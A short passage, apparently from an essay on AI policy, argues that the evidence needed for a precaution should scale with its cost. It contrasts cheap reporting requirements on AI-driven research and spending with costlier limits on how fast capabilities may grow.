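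The burden of proof should therefore depend on the precaution. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their spending between staff and computing power. That would cost relatively little, and the figures would help estimate the returns to research effort, which the two sides disagree about. They also suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Such limits could delay benefits for years, so they would need much stronger evidence.
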